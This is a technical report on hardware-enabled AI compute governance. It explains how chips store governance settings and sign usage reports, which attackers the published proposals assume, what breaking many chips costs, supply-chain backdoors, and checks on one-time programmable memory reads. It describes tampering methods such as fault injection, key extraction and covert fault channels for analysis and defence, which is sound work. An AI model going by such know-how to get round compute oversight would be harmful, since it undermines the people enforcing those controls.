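# Protecting usage reports and governance settings on AI chips against tampering

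## What the settings and reports are, and where a chip keeps them

Hardware-enabled governance is a family of proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence through the chips that train and run it. These chips are AI accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Under the proposals, each chip would hold governance settings and issue usage reports. A governance setting is a stored value that fixes what a chip may do or whose licences it accepts. A usage report is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, its state or the computing it has done. Neither is very useful if the chip's owner can change it, and the owner has physical access to the chip, along with tools, time and sometimes a strong motive.

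Most chip security was developed to stop outsiders from stealing the owner's secrets or taking over the machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that with governance, the user becomes a possible attacker.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, introduced the term "on-chip governance" in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The report responded to problems with US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers were getting around the restrictions, and wider restrictions would lose American firms customers. The report proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware (the low-level software that runs the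 chip) was valid and current and the chip held an up-to-date operating licence, where the rules required one. The same hardware would let users prove claims to outsiders, such as how much computing a training run had used. Many of the parts already exist in phones and servers, but the commercial versions are not designed to stop a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them adequately.

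### Who would want such a chip

An exporting government wants to know where its chips went. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives the example of a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Officials have no reliable way to find out who holds a chip after export, so they restrict whole categories of buyer, including harmless buyers. If chips could prove their rough location, or stopped working unless their licence was renewed, officials could write narrower rules.

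Treaty partners have a harder problem. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on chips with built-in compliance checks, starts from the premise that punishing a violation afterward is useless if the violation is itself the catastrophe. Each side therefore needs to be confident in advance that the others are technically unable to break the agreement. Without that confidence, as O'Gara and colleagues describe, each party suspects the others of cheating and races ahead to avoid being left behind.

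Manufacturers have commercial reasons to control how their chips are used after sale. Nvidia sells some GPUs for gaming and others for data centres, but some customers have bought the gaming GPUs in bulk for AI training, against the terms of service. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on chips it has shipped.

One objection to a setting the owner cannot change is that it gives power to whoever can change it. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which had a built-in back door that gave government agencies access to private communications. Concerns about privacy and weak design kept it from wide use. With this precedent in mind, O'Gara and colleagues suggest, among other safeguards, that changes to the mechanism should need the agreement of several international parties, and that chips could apply some rules locally and send no data to anyone.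 These safeguards also depend on a stored value, the key or keys the chip uses to recognise a legitimate instruction.

### The settings and the reports

Six kinds of governance setting recur in the proposals:

- Device identity: a number unique to the chip, normally tied to a private key that no other chip holds.
- Licence-checking key: the public key of a regulator or manufacturer, with which the chip tells a genuine licence from a forgery.
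- Usage limit: the amount of work a licence allows, together with a record of the licences the chip has already spent.
- Permitted cluster or place: a list or maximum number of other chips with which this one may exchange data at high speed, or a region where it may not run.
- Debug lock: a value that closes the test port through which engineers inspect and control a chip during development.
- Minimum firmware version: a number below which the chip rejects firmware, even firmware with a genuine signature.

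The simplest usage report is proof of identity. A verifier sends a nonce, a value used only once, and the chip signs it with its private key. If the signed answer also covers the firmware the chip is running, the result is attestation, which is cryptographic proof to a remote party of which chip is answering and what state it is in. A location report also times the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer that returns within ten milliseconds comes from a chip at most 1,500 kilometres from the server that sent the nonce. Reports of operations performed need a meter on the chip, which might count clock cycles, arithmetic operations or transfers to memory. Reports of workload type are less certain because they identify large-scale AI training indirectly, from signs such as the number of chips at work and how steadily they run near full throughput.

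A separate processor could produce the report instead of the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an auxiliary "guarantee processor" that would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a sealed enclosure, and sign claims about what passes through it. The settings would then be stored on that processor, which would need the same protection.

### Memory that changes only once

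Chips keep their most basic settings in one-time programmable (OTP) memory, on-chip memory whose bits can be changed only once, permanently. Microchip, a microcontroller maker, documents OTP memory in which every bit starts as 0 and programming changes it to 1. The uses it lists are typical: calibration values, chip identifiers, keys, and a switch that disables the debug port.

Two kinds of bit cell are common, eFuses and antifuses. An eFuse is a thin conducting strip that a programming current breaks. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs with secret keys, describes an antifuse as a standard transistor that has high resistance until a high programming voltage punches a permanent conducting path through its insulating layer. Antifuse cells are relatively small and scale to a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, which makes them attractive for advanced chips. Programming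 physically damages both kinds of cell, and no circuit on the chip can repair the damage. Flash memory, by contrast, stores electric charge, which a circuit can remove.

Although a fuse bit programmed to 1 stays 1, any bit still at 0 can be changed unless something else blocks writing. *RTFM* (2024), a comparison of security manuals for small connected devices, describes a microcontroller that stores fingerprints of its trusted firmware keys in eFuses, with room for three. Its maker advises revoking every unused slot so that an attacker can't add a key later. Large processors can have the same weakness. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), AMD's EPYC Milan server processors blocked later reads of a secret fuse region but by default left it open to writes, which was enough for an attacker to recover the secret behind the processor's attestation key.

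To read an OTP bit, a sensing circuit detects at start-up whether current passes through the cell and turns the result into a 0 or a 1. The best public account of what happens next comes from OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that checks firmware and holds the identity key. OpenTitan serves as a stand-in here because AI chip makers publish little about their own roots of trust. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the memory controller senses the hardware settings once per power cycle and copies them into shadow registers, which are ordinary storage on the chip, and the rest of the chip works from those copies. Until the controller has finished its checks, its outputs stay at safe defaults, such as "no access" for an item that restricts access. If a check fails later, the outputs return to those defaults. A new value written to the memory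 has no effect until the next power-up.

This arrangement is convenient because hardware needs immediate access to all its settings at the same time, and the memory can be read only a few bits at a time. But it leaves two copies of each setting, one that is physically hard to reverse and one that a stray disturbance might flip. OpenTitan's design therefore protects both copies, and its controller compares them at irregular intervals while the chip runs.

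Permanent memory does not necessarily keep its contents secret. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, showed that a laboratory with failure-analysis equipment can read the bits of a widely used antifuse memory that vendors had promoted as high-security. They worked on a 40-nanometre process, much coarser than that of current AI accelerators, so the result only partly applies to them. Extracting the key that checks licences would do no harm, because that key is public, but extracting the private key that signs usage reports would let an attacker forge them.

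### Which settings belong in it

OTP memory suits values that fit in a few bits and either never change or change in only one direction. Device identity is the clearest case. The minimum firmware version also fits, because programming another bit can raise it and nothing can lower it. A debug lock fits if programming the bit closes the port. However, chipmakers want to examine broken chips that are returned, so OpenTitan leaves its life-cycle setting permanently open to updates. This lets a chip in the field move to a repair state, and OpenTitan stores a secret unlock token for that move. Anyone relying on a debug lock for governance should ask who holds the equivalent token.

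A chip can count the licences it has used by burning one bit for each, so that a used licence can never count as new. Frequent licences take many bits. Petrie (2025) estimates in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that daily licences over five years would take about 2,000 antifuse bits. He adds that writing them needs a high-voltage supply from outside the memory, which an attacker might disable. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) guesses that existing chips have only tens or hundreds of spare eFuse bits. With 100 bits, a chip could use one licence about every 18 days for five years. A regulator who wants short licences would need chips designed to support them.

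OTP memory cannot hold a running balance that falls with every clock cycle. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip forfeits the rest of a licence when it loses power, because saving the balance would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot.

Rules about clusters and places change when technicians replace failed accelerators or governments revise their lists of restricted countries, so these settings need signed, updatable firmware, or signed messages that the firmware accepts.

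Proposals differ on where to keep the regulator's licence-checking key. Petrie's 2024 design puts it inside the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it. This makes the key easy to replace, but also lets anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing key replace it. His 2025 design instead hardwires the key into the circuit layout (mask ROM), arguing that antifuses written after manufacture could be misconfigured, accidentally or deliberately. A hardwired key avoids that risk but can't be replaced if the matching private key leaks. OTP memory falls between firmware and mask ROM, since the manufacturer can give each batch its own key and can revoke a key if it reserved bits for doing so.

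Even settings stored in firmware depend on one-time programmable (OTP) memory. Before the chip accepts firmware, it checks the signature using a key stored in OTP memory and checks the release against a version number stored there. If the chip misreads these few hundred bits during the checks, it can accept firmware that overrides every setting.

### From a stored key to a signed report

Petrie's 2024 scheme, called offline licensing, is a good worked example because it uses only features that many chips already have. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has the essential ones. The scheme has the following stages, and a false value can enter at each in a different way.

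1. Manufacture. The maker writes the device identity, the secret behind the device's private key and a fingerprint of its own firmware-signing key into OTP memory, then locks it. A wrong value can enter at the factory, and so can a thief who keeps a copy of the private key. O'Gara and colleagues would have each chip generate its own key pair for that reason.

2. Start-up. The controller senses the memory and fills the shadow registers. A disturbance can corrupt the reading or, later, the copy, while the memory itself stays correct.

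3. Firmware check. The first code to run sits in unchangeable boot memory and is the root of trust. It checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of software, which checks the one after. On the commercial chip in *Towards Runtime Customizable Trusted Execution Environment on FPGA-SoC* (2023), this chain runs from boot memory all the way to the Linux operating system. An induced error can make a check pass when it should fail. A stolen signing key makes bad firmware look genuine. And an old release with a known flaw will still load if nobody has raised the minimum version.

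4. Licence check. The firmware accepts a licence if it names this device, carries a higher serial number than any licence used before, states a sensible allowance, and bears the regulator's signature. Petrie's sample licence is for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, about a week of use at 1.7 gigahertz. If the record of used licences sits in ordinary flash memory, the owner can restore an earlier state and spend the same licence again.

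5. Metering. The chip deducts clock cycles from the allowance and halts at zero. Someone who interferes with the meter's wiring, or finds a way to run work that avoids the usage check, gets free computing. Petrie suggests redundant meters, with the loss of the remaining allowance as the penalty when they disagree.

6. Signing. The firmware gathers the device identity, the firmware version, the minimum version and the licence record, adds the verifier's nonce, and signs the lot with the device's private key. A copied key can sign any fiction from any machine. Without the nonce, last month's honest report could pass for today's.

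7. Verification. The recipient checks the signature against the manufacturer's list of public keys. A wrong entry on that list can admit a false device. The owner can also just leave some chips out of the account.

### Altered, misread, or simply untrue

These openings amount to three different failures, and it matters which of them a defence addresses.

A setting is altered when the stored value itself changes. Every later reading then returns the same false value, so rereading it doesn't help. To detect the change, the chip or an inspector must compare the value with something else, such as a checksum stored beside it or the maker's records. OTP memory helps because its bits can't be changed from 1 back to 0, provided that the designer chose codes in which extra 1s can only tighten a rule or make the value invalid.

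A setting is misread when the memory holds the correct value but the chip acts on a different one. The misreading lasts until the next power-up at most, and an inspector who examines the memory afterwards will find only correct values. Randomised and cross-checked reads are useful because a second reading at an unpredictable moment has a real chance of exposing the misreading.

A report can also be false even when every setting is intact and every reading is correct, and checks on memory reads do not prevent this. O'Gara and colleagues note that a cryptographic module may work perfectly on corrupted input and so produce a valid signature on a wrong number. An owner might also disguise a training run by padding it with irrelevant computation, split it across several data centres, or sign reports with a key copied from a chip that is now elsewhere.

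Three further terms describe how a protection deals with interference. A tamper-resistant part is hard to alter; O'Gara and colleagues define it more strictly, as one that raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers, though not all. A tamper-evident part shows signs that someone has altered it, which helps only if somebody inspects it. A tamper-responsive part acts when someone interferes with it, for example by erasing its own keys so that it can no longer sign reports. Tamper-responsive parts can also raise false alarms. If each chip in a cluster of 10,000 raised one in ten years, the operator would have to deal with nearly three a day.

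The proposals differ over how much of this they need. CNAS saw tamper-evidence as a feasible next step and paired it with ownership records and some form of physical inspection. The 2024 flexHEG memo aimed to do without chip registries, location checks and even human inspectors. It could do so only by requiring that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check and keep the chip working, even through sophisticated physical tampering.

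## Which attackers the proposals assume

How much tampering a chip has to withstand depends on who holds it and what they stand to gain. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone trying to get around a mechanism, including a company evading a reporting rule or a hostile state. Its report considers minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts. Covert adversaries cheat only if they expect to go undetected, while open adversaries cheat even if they will be detected.

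Ordinary chip security assumes a milder attacker than either. Many processors now have a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to shield code and data even from the machine's operator. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), current versions are secure only if the manufacturer is honest and nobody with physical access attacks the hardware. The second assumption may hold for a cloud company with a reputation to lose, but not for an owner who wants to run a chip without a licence.

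### The published threat models

Petrie's 2025 design for off-switches, which spreads thousands of small licence-checking circuits across each chip, has the most concrete target. It is meant to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The main attacker it assumes is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. Petrie also describes a harder case, in which a state has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. Such a state may have helped to design or make the chips, may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography, and may already own the tools for physical attacks.

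Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sort attackers by the purpose of the rules. Under domestic oversight, the attacker is an AI developer that would cheat if it could do so unnoticed. Fear of whistleblowers keeps the number of employees involved small. If inspectors make random visits, the developer must hide its tampering well or limit it to a few chips that it could plausibly report as lost. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees, as an example of how large such a deception can grow.

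In treaty verification, a state takes the developer's place as the attacker, with perhaps hundreds of specialists. It still has to tamper in secret, because verification would serve no purpose if the government were willing to break the treaty openly. Treaty enforcement requires stronger protection, because the chips must keep enforcing the rules even after a government has publicly abandoned them and put thousands of experts to work on defeating the protection. In the last scenario, defence of AI systems, the owner wants the protection to hold, and the attacker is an outsider or a rogue employee trying to steal something such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

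*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) ranks attackers by their resources. Commercial firms mostly look for weak firmware or flaws in the licence check. Well-funded groups outside government can also buy equipment to disturb a chip's voltage or work out its keys from its power use. States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wires and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. Ansari wants circumvention to cost the first two groups more than compliance. Against states, Ansari aims only to ensure that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find, an approach modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) inspections of nuclear sites.

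| Attacker | Has the chips? | Needs secrecy? | Chips to defeat | Exposure to inspection | Role in design or manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie: secret project | Yes | Yes | 10,000 or more | None assumed | Not stated |
| Petrie: state | Yes | No | 10,000 or more | None assumed | Possible |
| Petrie and Aarne: domestic developer | Yes, or rents them remotely | Yes | A few, if inspectors visit | Random visits possible | Not stated |
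| Petrie and Aarne: state under verification | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Random visits | Possible |
| Petrie and Aarne: state breaking a treaty | Yes | Not after an open break | Thousands or millions | Can refuse it | Possible |
| Petrie and Aarne: thief of model weights | Sometimes | Not stated | One may be enough | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ansari: commercial firm | Yes, but attacks mostly through software | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
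| Ansari: non-state group | Yes | Not stated | Selected chips | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ansari: state | Yes | Yes, in effect | A whole production run, through the supply chain | Inspection, dissection and registry checks | Yes |

Ansari's standard for states works only if the state wants to hide its tampering, because a state that openly unlocks its chips has no reason to worry about leaving evidence. Petrie and Aarne therefore accept a tamper-evident enclosure for verification, but for enforcement they want one that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the rules.

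### How the attacker changes the verdict

A chip could, for example, reread its settings from OTP memory at unpredictable moments and halt if two readings differ. Whether this is good protection depends on all five points in the table.

Most ways of causing a misreading require physical possession of the chip. A customer who rents it through a cloud service can't attach anything to its power supply, though some risk remains. Ansari's list of past failures in Intel's trusted execution environment includes Plundervolt, in which software alone disturbed the processor's voltage. An owner with a workbench can try an attack thousands of times. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on checking AI agreements between rival states, warns that attackers can also practise on replicas and then use only the methods that have proved reliable.

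The check is a greater threat to an attacker who needs secrecy, because if each halt produces a report, one failed attempt on a monitored chip may expose the operation. An attacker working in the open can restart the chip and try again, so the check must trigger a harsher response, such as erasing a key. An alarm is also not proof of tampering, because hardware fails on its own. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report that training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. The working draft calls this the attribution problem. An alarm deters less if a cheat can pass it off as a malfunction, but the agreement collapses if the other side treats every malfunction as cheating.

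The number of chips matters because an attacker who wanted to run 10,000 of them on false settings would have to repeat the disturbance on every chip after every restart. That would be a lot of work, but the attacker could avoid much of it if one misreading let them install firmware that stays in place or revealed a secret that other chips share.

Inspectors can't tell from the memory itself whether it was misread in the past, but they may notice altered circuit boards, opened chip packages or unexpected laboratory equipment. At a site closed to inspectors, the check has to work without this evidence.

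Finally, an attacker who helped design the chip may know how it picks its supposedly unpredictable moments, or may have excluded one setting from the check. Petrie and Aarne give similar examples for other parts, such as an enclosure that a state has secretly made vulnerable to one kind of laser attack.

### What it costs to break many chips

Suppose an attacker spends a fixed sum F on finding a way to unlock chips and then c on applying it to each one. Unlocking n chips costs F + cn in total, or F/n + c per chip. If Petrie's secret project spent its whole $1 billion on finding the method, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $100,000 plus c per chip, and unlocking 100,000 would cost $10,000 plus c per chip.

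Data-centre accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, though prices vary widely by model and buyer. At an assumed price of $30,000, 10,000 chips cost $300 million, and unlocking them would cost more than three times as much as buying them. For 100,000 chips, unlocking would add only a third to the purchase cost. If an unlocked chip is worth V to the attacker, the attack pays once n is greater than F/(V − c). With V at $30,000, that threshold is about 33,000 chips if c is zero and 50,000 if c is $10,000, and the attack never pays if c is as high as V.

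The purchase price is only a rough guide to V. A firm that could buy a licence or rent computing elsewhere will not pay more than those alternatives cost. A government with no legal way to get advanced chips might pay several times the market price. If V were $150,000 a chip, a method that cost $1 billion to find would be worth finding even for 10,000 chips, provided c stayed below $50,000.

10,000 chips may also not be the right threshold. Petrie and Aarne note that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs over 56 days. Spread over so few chips, a discovery costing $1 billion would come to about $488,000 per chip. But an attacker who needs only 2,048 chips can use a method that would be too slow for 100,000, so any defence that relies on making each attack laborious is weaker against an attacker who needs fewer chips.

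Failures also raise the cost per working chip. If tampering destroys half the chips, each working chip uses up a second one, which adds $30,000 to c at the assumed price. At a 90 per cent success rate, failures add about $3,300. Time can also be a tighter limit than money. If each chip takes a day on a specialised machine, 10,000 chips would occupy one machine for 27 years, or 100 machines for 100 days. Petrie and Aarne name success rate, equipment, time and cost as the factors that determine whether a hardware attack can spread.

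Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. Petrie and Aarne, by contrast, think a state that found a weakness in the hardware could set up a systematic process for disabling the protection on many accelerators. Neither work gives a figure for c, the cost per chip, and Petrie and Aarne say this cost is hard to estimate even for the best existing secure enclosures. The $1 billion budget in Petrie's threat model counts against Ansari's view, because if the method were already known, that budget would pay for $100,000 of work on each of 10,000 chips. Ansari's conclusion therefore holds only if c is very high or if machines and skilled people are scarce, and nobody has published a measurement of either for a current AI accelerator.

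### Methods that work once and methods that work everywhere

Some attacks cost almost nothing per chip. An attacker who finds a flaw in the firmware may be able to compromise every chip that runs that firmware. One who steals a licence-signing key can produce any number of valid licences. Petrie and Aarne describe a less obvious case, in which opening an enclosure destroys the key that the accelerator needs to decrypt its firmware. With one readable copy of that firmware, an attacker can get every accelerator of the same type working again, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

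Other attacks must be repeated for each chip. Editing a circuit with an ion beam changes only that chip, and extracting a private key unique to one chip gives access only to that chip's identity. A designer can push attackers towards this kind of attack by giving each chip its own secrets. Where chips must share a secret, having fewer chips share each one limits the damage. Petrie suggests a different licence key for each batch, so that a stolen key unlocks only one batch. This reduces n in the formula, so the thief can spread the cost of the theft over fewer chips.

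An attacker sometimes needs to break only one chip. A thief who extracts model weights from a single device has the whole model, so a protection that costs $1 million per chip to break would not be enough for a model worth more than that. Usage reports can similarly fail because of one copied signing key. A protection may therefore be strong enough to enforce 10,000 licences but too weak to guarantee any particular report.

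### How secure is secure enough

Petrie and Aarne propose that circumvention should cost more than it gains, for most actors in most circumstances. For an open attacker, the cost is roughly F + cn. A covert attacker also has to consider the penalty for discovery. The working draft uses a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. Several modest checks can together be a strong deterrent, because a cheater has to evade all of them every time.

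This is a lower standard than unbreakable hardware, and it depends partly on politics, because the penalty has to be enough to deter tampering. For a company, the penalty might be a fine or the loss of its licence, but a state that expects a decisive military advantage from AI may not fear any penalty that other states can credibly threaten. Petrie and Aarne wrongly cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where surprise inspections discouraged cheating even though verification was imperfect. The convention has no inspection regime, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

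A government with an undeclared data centre would not need to tamper with the chips in its declared ones. The working draft calls chip tracking a very important problem but leaves it out of scope.

### Weaknesses built in before delivery

Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat than attacks on finished chips when the attacker is a state. Someone at the design firm, the foundry or the packaging plant could insert a back door that every chip in the production run would carry. In the cost formula, F may be very large, but c is close to zero and n may run to millions. For OTP memory, the obvious place for a back door would be the circuit that senses the bits or copies them into the shadow registers. It could then supply false values that match on every reread.

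Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a statistical sample of finished chips and comparing them with it. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known technique can image them all without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a clean result for one doesn't guarantee that another is unaltered. Random sampling constrains an attacker who needs to alter many chips, but it offers almost no protection if one altered chip is enough, for instance to let an outsider into a group of chips that trust each other and share unencrypted data.

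Dissection might also miss the change. The working draft describes an experiment in which researchers hid a flaw in a chip by altering the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, and the flaw was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The draft adds that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

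It concludes that the field should largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states both trust. Each side would use its own devices and check them against the other side's, and the two would jointly inspect only simple analogue parts, such as the splitters that copy an optical signal. Petrie and Aarne still hope for an open design that outsiders can audit, though they concede that deliberate, subtle weaknesses may be very hard to rule out. They also warn about parts fitted after manufacture, because someone could divert some of the accelerators before the guarantee processor is added. Putting that processor on the main chip makes diversion harder, but it takes longer and increases dependence on the chipmaker.

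Much of this matters less when the attacker is a company or a private group and the chipmaker is honest. O'Gara and colleagues warn that anti-tamper techniques may have to withstand state-level actors. This warning applies most strongly to agreements in which the chipmakers are parties.

### When the lawful owner is the target

An attacker could use a circuit designed to stop unlicensed chips to stop licensed ones too. Petrie therefore sets a second security goal, that nobody should be able to use the off-switch to block legitimate work, secretly extract data or manipulate computations. Petrie and Aarne describe the most extreme threat, in which a state plants a back door in a rival's accelerators. The back door could shut the chips down on a signal or a timer, or it could introduce small, unpredictable errors that slow the rival's research without an obvious cause. They compare the second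 method to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

An attacker could disable the chips without touching them. Destroying every copy of the authority's licence-signing key would permanently disable all chips that depend on it. Cutting the connection to the authority would stop them once their current licences ran out. Since a chip that loses power also loses its allowance, a power cut followed by a network failure could idle a data centre. Petrie suggests keeping backups of the key in several places, issuing licences that last for days, and delivering emergency licences by satellite or on a storage device. But more copies of the key would give thieves more chances to steal it, and longer licences would let a stolen chip run for longer.

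Saboteurs can exploit tamper detection. In Petrie's design, a detector that senses a voltage disturbance can reset the chip's usage allowance, so a saboteur with access to the power supply could set off the detector and halt the chip. If detection instead triggered permanent destruction, as Petrie and Aarne propose for treaty enforcement, the same saboteur could destroy the owner's hardware. A more sensitive detector catches more attacks but makes this sabotage easier.

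A spy needs a way to get data out, and a licensing system provides one. Petrie estimates that a chip must send about 10 kilobytes of nonces to request its licences, and he accepts that this may worry operators whose data centres have no outside connection. Nonces look random, so the owner can't easily tell whether they contain a hidden message. In the working draft's scheme, a malicious inspecting state could try to get information out through the monitoring equipment or by recruiting the inspectors. It could also trigger faults on purpose, since each fault can convey one bit. The draft proposes that both sides agree in advance on how many faults are acceptable.

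Good engineering cannot prevent the holder of a genuine key from refusing to issue a licence, and tamper detectors would not detect the refusal because the chip would be working as designed. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist giving this leverage to a few producing countries, at present mainly the United States, and notes that the IAEA has no power to switch off a nuclear plant remotely. Petrie's proposal to require several independent parties to sign each licence makes the key harder to steal. But depending on how many signatures are required, it could also let one party stop the owner's chips by withholding its signature.

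## How a chip can check what it reads from one-time programmable memory

A chip can detect a misread setting by comparing two things that should agree, such as two readings of the same bits or a value and its checksum. This check cannot detect a fault that changes both in matching ways or occurs after the comparison.

### Repeated reads

The simplest check is for the chip to read a setting several times and continue only if all the readings match. This detects a brief disturbance that corrupts one reading, but not a change to the memory cell itself, which makes every reading wrong in the same way.

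Suppose a chip reads a value three times and accepts it only if all three readings match. If an attacker's disturbance corrupts each read independently with probability 0.1, all three reads fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. This is the attacker's best case, because the false readings must also match, which is likely if the disturbance forces every bit to 0. A majority vote would be much weaker, because at least two of the three reads fail with probability 0.028. Voting is useful against ordinary hardware faults, since the chip keeps working after one bad read, but a chip that might be attacked should stop at any disagreement.

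A one-in-a-thousand chance of success is good protection against a single attempt, but the owner can restart the chip and try again. At one attempt per second, the owner has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within 17 minutes and a 95 per cent chance within 50. Reading the memory six times would raise the average wait to nearly 12 days, which is still practical for someone who needs to succeed only once.

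Extra reads also stop helping if one disturbance can corrupt them all. Reads of the same cell usually share a sensing circuit, a reference voltage and a bus. Suppose there is a 0.01 probability that disturbing anything they share corrupts all the reads at once, and that the reads otherwise fail independently as before. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011. Ten reads lower this only to about 0.010. To do better, the designer has to reduce what the reads share, for example by keeping a second copy of the setting in another memory block with its own sensing circuit.

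Shared failures occur in complex chips. In *Electromagnetic fault injection against a System-on-Chip, toward new micro-architectural fault models* (2019), Trouchkine, Bukasa and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses to disturb the 1.2-gigahertz processor of a Raspberry Pi 3, a small hobby computer. The pulses could corrupt the caches, which hold recent copies of data and instructions, and the unit that translates memory addresses. Software that read a setting three times through a corrupted cache could get the same false copy each time. The experiment shows that speed and complexity alone don't protect a chip, but it can't give a failure rate for a hardened AI chip because the processor had no special protection against such pulses.

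### Random order and random timing

A chip can also read the memory in a random order, which makes it harder for an attacker to target a particular word. If it reads 64 words this way at start-up, an attacker who can disturb only one read has a 1 in 64 chance of hitting the intended word. Most misses will corrupt another word, which a checksum over all 64 could reveal. Random order doesn't help against a disturbance that lasts through the whole sequence, and it helps less if the attacker would benefit from corrupting any of several words.

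Random delays work in a similar way. Suppose a read can fall at any of 1,000 moments, and a disturbance at the right moment works one time in ten. Each attempt then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and an attacker making one attempt per second waits a little under three hours on average. Trouchkine and colleagues faced unplanned delays of this kind because their target's caches made the timing of memory accesses hard to predict. They concluded that this was no great obstacle, since an attacker only has to keep trying until the right effect appears. To make a single map of the chip's sensitive areas, they made 27 attempts at each of 1,600 positions, or 43,200 in total.

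Random delays are much more effective when the number of attempts is limited. If the chip in this example allowed only ten attempts, the attacker's chance of success would be 0.1 per cent. The delays must also be unpredictable. A chip that starts its random number generator from the same seed after every restart will repeat the same delays, and the attacker can learn them.

### Guard reads

A guard read is a read of a known value just before or after a sensitive read. The chip might read a word that the maker has fixed as alternating 0s and 1s, then the setting, then the fixed word again. If either guard read is wrong, the chip discards the setting and raises an alarm. The word alternates because a disturbance that pushes bits towards 0 would not show in a word of all 0s. Guard reads are well suited to detecting disturbances that last longer than one read, such as a sagging supply voltage.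 One guard word can serve every setting.

Repeated reads miss a disturbance that fits between them. If a read takes ten cycles of a 24-megahertz clock, the gap is about 0.4 microseconds, hundreds of times longer than a clock cycle on the processor that Trouchkine and colleagues disturbed.

Guard reads can also miss a stale value. If the sensing circuit loses power after the first guard read, its output may keep the guard word. The chip then receives the guard word instead of the setting, and the second guard read still looks correct. An attacker got past the guard reads of the RP2350, a microcontroller whose maker invited public attacks. Designers can limit the harm by choosing a guard word that would be invalid, or as restrictive as possible, if the chip read it as a setting.

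### Storing a value with its complement

A memory can store each bit beside its opposite, so that 0 becomes 01 and 1 becomes 10. The chip rejects the pairs 00 and 11, so it catches a disturbance that forces all bits to the same value. If each stored bit has an independent 1 in 100 chance of flipping, a pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming the other valid pair.

Complement storage also protects data in OTP memory against alteration. Because bits can change only from 0 to 1, the pair 01 can become 11, which is invalid, but never 10. The method takes twice as many bits, so a 256-bit key fingerprint needs 512, and nobody can update the setting later. That permanence is acceptable for a device identity but not for a minimum firmware version, which has to rise. Complement storage also does not detect when the chip fetches a different, valid word from elsewhere in the memory.

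### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code adds check bits calculated from the data. With eight check bits for every 64 data bits, a standard code can correct any single wrong bit and detect any two. This takes 12.5 per cent more storage, compared with 100 per cent more for storing the complement of every bit.

Engineers developed these codes for accidental errors, but an attacker may cause many errors at once. Three wrong bits can look like one wrong bit, in which case the chip "corrects" them into another false value. In an ordinary linear code, all 0s, check bits included, is a valid word, so a read that returns only 0s passes. Open Se Cura's *OTP Controller Technical Specification*, an older copy of the specification for OpenTitan's memory controller, addresses this problem with a rule that all 0s and all 1s should stand for an invalid or inert setting wherever possible.

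A code offers less protection if the attacker knows how it works. For example, Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015) note in *TPAD* that a check that counts the 1s in a word misses any change that keeps the count the same. Their design is meant to catch malicious circuits that an untrusted factory might add to a chip, so it uses a randomly chosen code that is kept secret from the factory. With r check bits, this kind of code detects every single-bit error, and its detection rate for larger errors approaches 1 − 0.5<sup>r</sup>, which is 87.5 per cent for three check bits and 99.6 per cent for eight. Their test chip with three check bits detected 87.5 per cent of attacks that flipped random input bits, as predicted.

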